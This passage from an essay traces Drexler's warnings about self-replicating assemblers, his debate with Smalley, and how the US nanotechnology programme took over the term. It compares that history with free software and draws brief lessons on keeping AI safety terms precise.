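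He also warned that such replicators, along with thinking machines, "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth" (quoted in Baum 2003, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*). If one machine and all its copies each made a new copy every hour, there would be about 17 million machines after a day (2^24). If nothing stopped them, they could consume everything in reach and leave what people came to call "grey goo". Drexler thought that someone would build assemblers sooner or later, so he wanted the United States and its allies to pursue the research vigorously and prepare for its abuse. Some founders of AI companies have reasoned in the same way.

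In the same year Drexler and Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute to tell the public about the promise and the danger. *Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) is the best account of what followed. It draws on interviews with 16 participants and an analysis of Foresight's newsletters, congressional hearings and hundreds of news stories. It describes a close-knit circle, mostly of engineers, who were also interested in AI, space and life extension. Like the rationalists later, the circle had an influential book, its own conferences and few supporters in universities. Most scientists who had heard of Drexler's ideas regarded them as science fiction.

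Politicians were more receptive. In 1992 Drexler testified at a congressional hearing that Al Gore chaired, presenting his technology as a clean way to make things.

### How the national programme took the word

By 1987, Britain's National Physical Laboratory had used "nanotechnology" for any work on devices between 0.1 and 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). This definition did not mention assemblers and covered much of existing chemistry and physics, so researchers could adopt the word without changing what they did. Open Philanthropy, which later looked into Drexler's proposal, gives carbon nanotubes as an example of nanotechnology unrelated to that proposal, because they don't let anyone build large objects by following a program.

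American scientists had a financial reason to follow. In the late 1990s Congress was rapidly increasing the budget for medical research while funding for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated. A lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that nanotechnology was a way to get politicians excited about these subjects again. In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a programme worth billions of dollars. Public funding for nanotechnology rose tenfold in both the United States and the European Union by 2005. Foresight received none of the American government's money.

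The researchers who got the programme approved had borrowed freely from Drexler's promises. A physicist recalled colleagues "hyping way beyond Drexler" to win that approval. The New Atlantis (2004) claimed that when politicians discussed nanotechnology, they were thinking of Drexler's machines, not stain-free trousers, and believed they were paying for the machines.

In March 1998, about six weeks after giving programmers the name "open source", Peterson complained that "wannabes looking for funding" had picked up the terminology of her own movement, nanotechnology. She expected that Foresight would have to keep moving to new terms, such as "molecular manufacturing".

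### Drexler against Smalley

Two months after Clinton's speech, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* magazine that nanotechnology and other new technologies could wipe out humanity. Michael Crichton's best-selling novel *Prey* (2002) described a swarm of tiny machines escaping from a laboratory. Scientists who had ignored the futurists now attacked them. "The research community needs to divorce itself from the lunatic fringe," the Stanford biophysicist Steven Block told *Science*.

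Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who won a Nobel Prize in 1996, became Drexler's main opponent. In 2001 he argued that a machine controlling every atom in a reaction would need many tiny fingers, which would be too fat to fit in the available space, and that atoms would stick to them. The two men debated the point in four letters, which *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003.

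Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. His assemblers would bring reactive molecules together in the right position and leave the rest to chemistry, as enzymes and ribosomes do in living cells. Smalley replied that enzymes need water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel or a crystal of silicon. He asked what other chemistry, if any, Drexler had in mind. Drexler described a miniature factory without enzymes, in which conveyors would move molecules about and keep apart any that might react wrongly. Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and he expected the list of reactions that would work reliably to be "very, very short".

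Drexler was right about the fingers, because he had been writing about positioning whole molecules since 1981. But Smalley's question about which reactions would work was the important one, and Drexler could answer it only with calculations. Other scientists also had doubts. George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist whom Ball quotes in *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction*, called assemblers "less the solution of a problem than the hope for a miracle". A contributor to *NanoDebate* (2005) objected that molecules are constantly jostled by their surroundings and have almost no inertia, so the machines in living cells work on a different principle from Drexler's gears and conveyors.

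Drexler asked twice in his letters for an independent review. Two days after the exchange appeared, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) became law. Its final version called for a single study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. According to Nanotechnology Now (2003), some people read this as a challenge to Drexler's supporters to prove their case. A National Research Council committee reported in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems could make, or how accurately. That was less than Drexler wanted, but it also fell short of Smalley's claim that assemblers were impossible, and nobody has built one since.

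### Whether chemistry or the source sank the warning

Smalley's history with the field is good evidence that chemists had real scientific objections. He told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his work on nanotechnology, and he spoke at Foresight's conferences in 1995 and 1997, so he is very unlikely to have rejected assemblers because he disliked the people who proposed them.

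But Smalley also had a reason to want the public to stop worrying, since he thought talk of nanotechnology's dangers threatened public support for it. European consumers had recently turned against genetically modified food, and researchers feared the same for nanotechnology. Smalley ended the exchange by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Drexler accused him of trying to "calm the public through false claims of impossibility".

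The timing suggests that money affected how scientists treated Drexler's warning. They mostly ignored him in the 1990s and attacked him once the warning could cost them funding. They also kept promising a revolution after rejecting the catastrophe he warned about, but if assemblers are impossible, they can bring neither abundance nor grey goo. Scientists could honestly expect a different revolution from nanotubes and new materials, but politicians and the public would often have been thinking of the one Drexler described.

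Chemists would probably have doubted grey goo no matter who warned of it. The futurists' reputation and the fear of losing money better explain why some scientists responded with contempt and why the national programme didn't investigate it sooner.

The warning did have one lasting effect. Granqvist and Laurila found that public alarm led the government to include ethical, legal and social questions in its research and workshops. In April 2003 Peterson testified at a congressional hearing on them, where long-term dangers dominated the discussion. No futurists attended the national programme's main workshop on these questions that December. The workshop's report covered the risks of new materials and unequal access to the technology, and largely dismissed self-replication. The chemist Vicki Colvin and others had urged attention to nanoparticles that might harm people's health, and researchers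 could test for such harm in a laboratory straight away. Drexler's circle had helped create an audience for safety research, but other people decided which dangers researchers would study.

Foresight also made concessions. Peterson announced in 2004 that it would say more about benefits, and she and Drexler both wanted less emphasis on self-replication so that people would take them seriously. By October 2005 its stated mission was to ensure "the beneficial implementation of nanotechnology", a goal Smalley could have endorsed.

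### The cases compared

| | Free software | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the separating | Programmers inside the movement, among them an early contributor to Stallman's foundation | Scientists and officials, nearly all from outside the futurist circle |
| What disappeared | The moral argument for users' freedom; the conditions on licences hardly changed | The assembler, and the warning about machines that copy themselves |
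| What influence the first advocates kept | A lot over licences, less over how businesses talk about software | A brief hearing in Congress, no share of the programme's money and little say in its safety research |

The table slightly understates Drexler's later standing. In August 2015, nearly thirty years after his book, he gave a keynote talk at a US Department of Energy workshop, published as *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks*. But he was presenting a manufacturing method, not directing a research programme.

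Stallman kept more influence than Foresight largely because he had written his idea into licences. A company that distributed GNU programs had to obey the licence terms even if its managers thought he was a communist, and the open source campaigners had practical reasons to keep his licence on their approved list. Foresight had promoted a vision of nanotechnology, but anyone could use the word for something else without its permission.

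AI safety has so far had a mix of the two outcomes. People from the movements have done some of the work of separating the ideas from their first advocates, but so have companies and governments, which renamed their testing institutes. Tests for dangerous abilities have survived the change of names, and Microsoft's draft code keeps the rule that a model must accept shutdown but leaves out the philosophy behind it. The movements' members also have far more money and hold many more jobs in the industry than Foresight did. But "safety test" is as loose a term as "nanotechnology" was in 2000. Unless advocates get a precise definition into laws and contracts, a company can keep the term and run an easier test.
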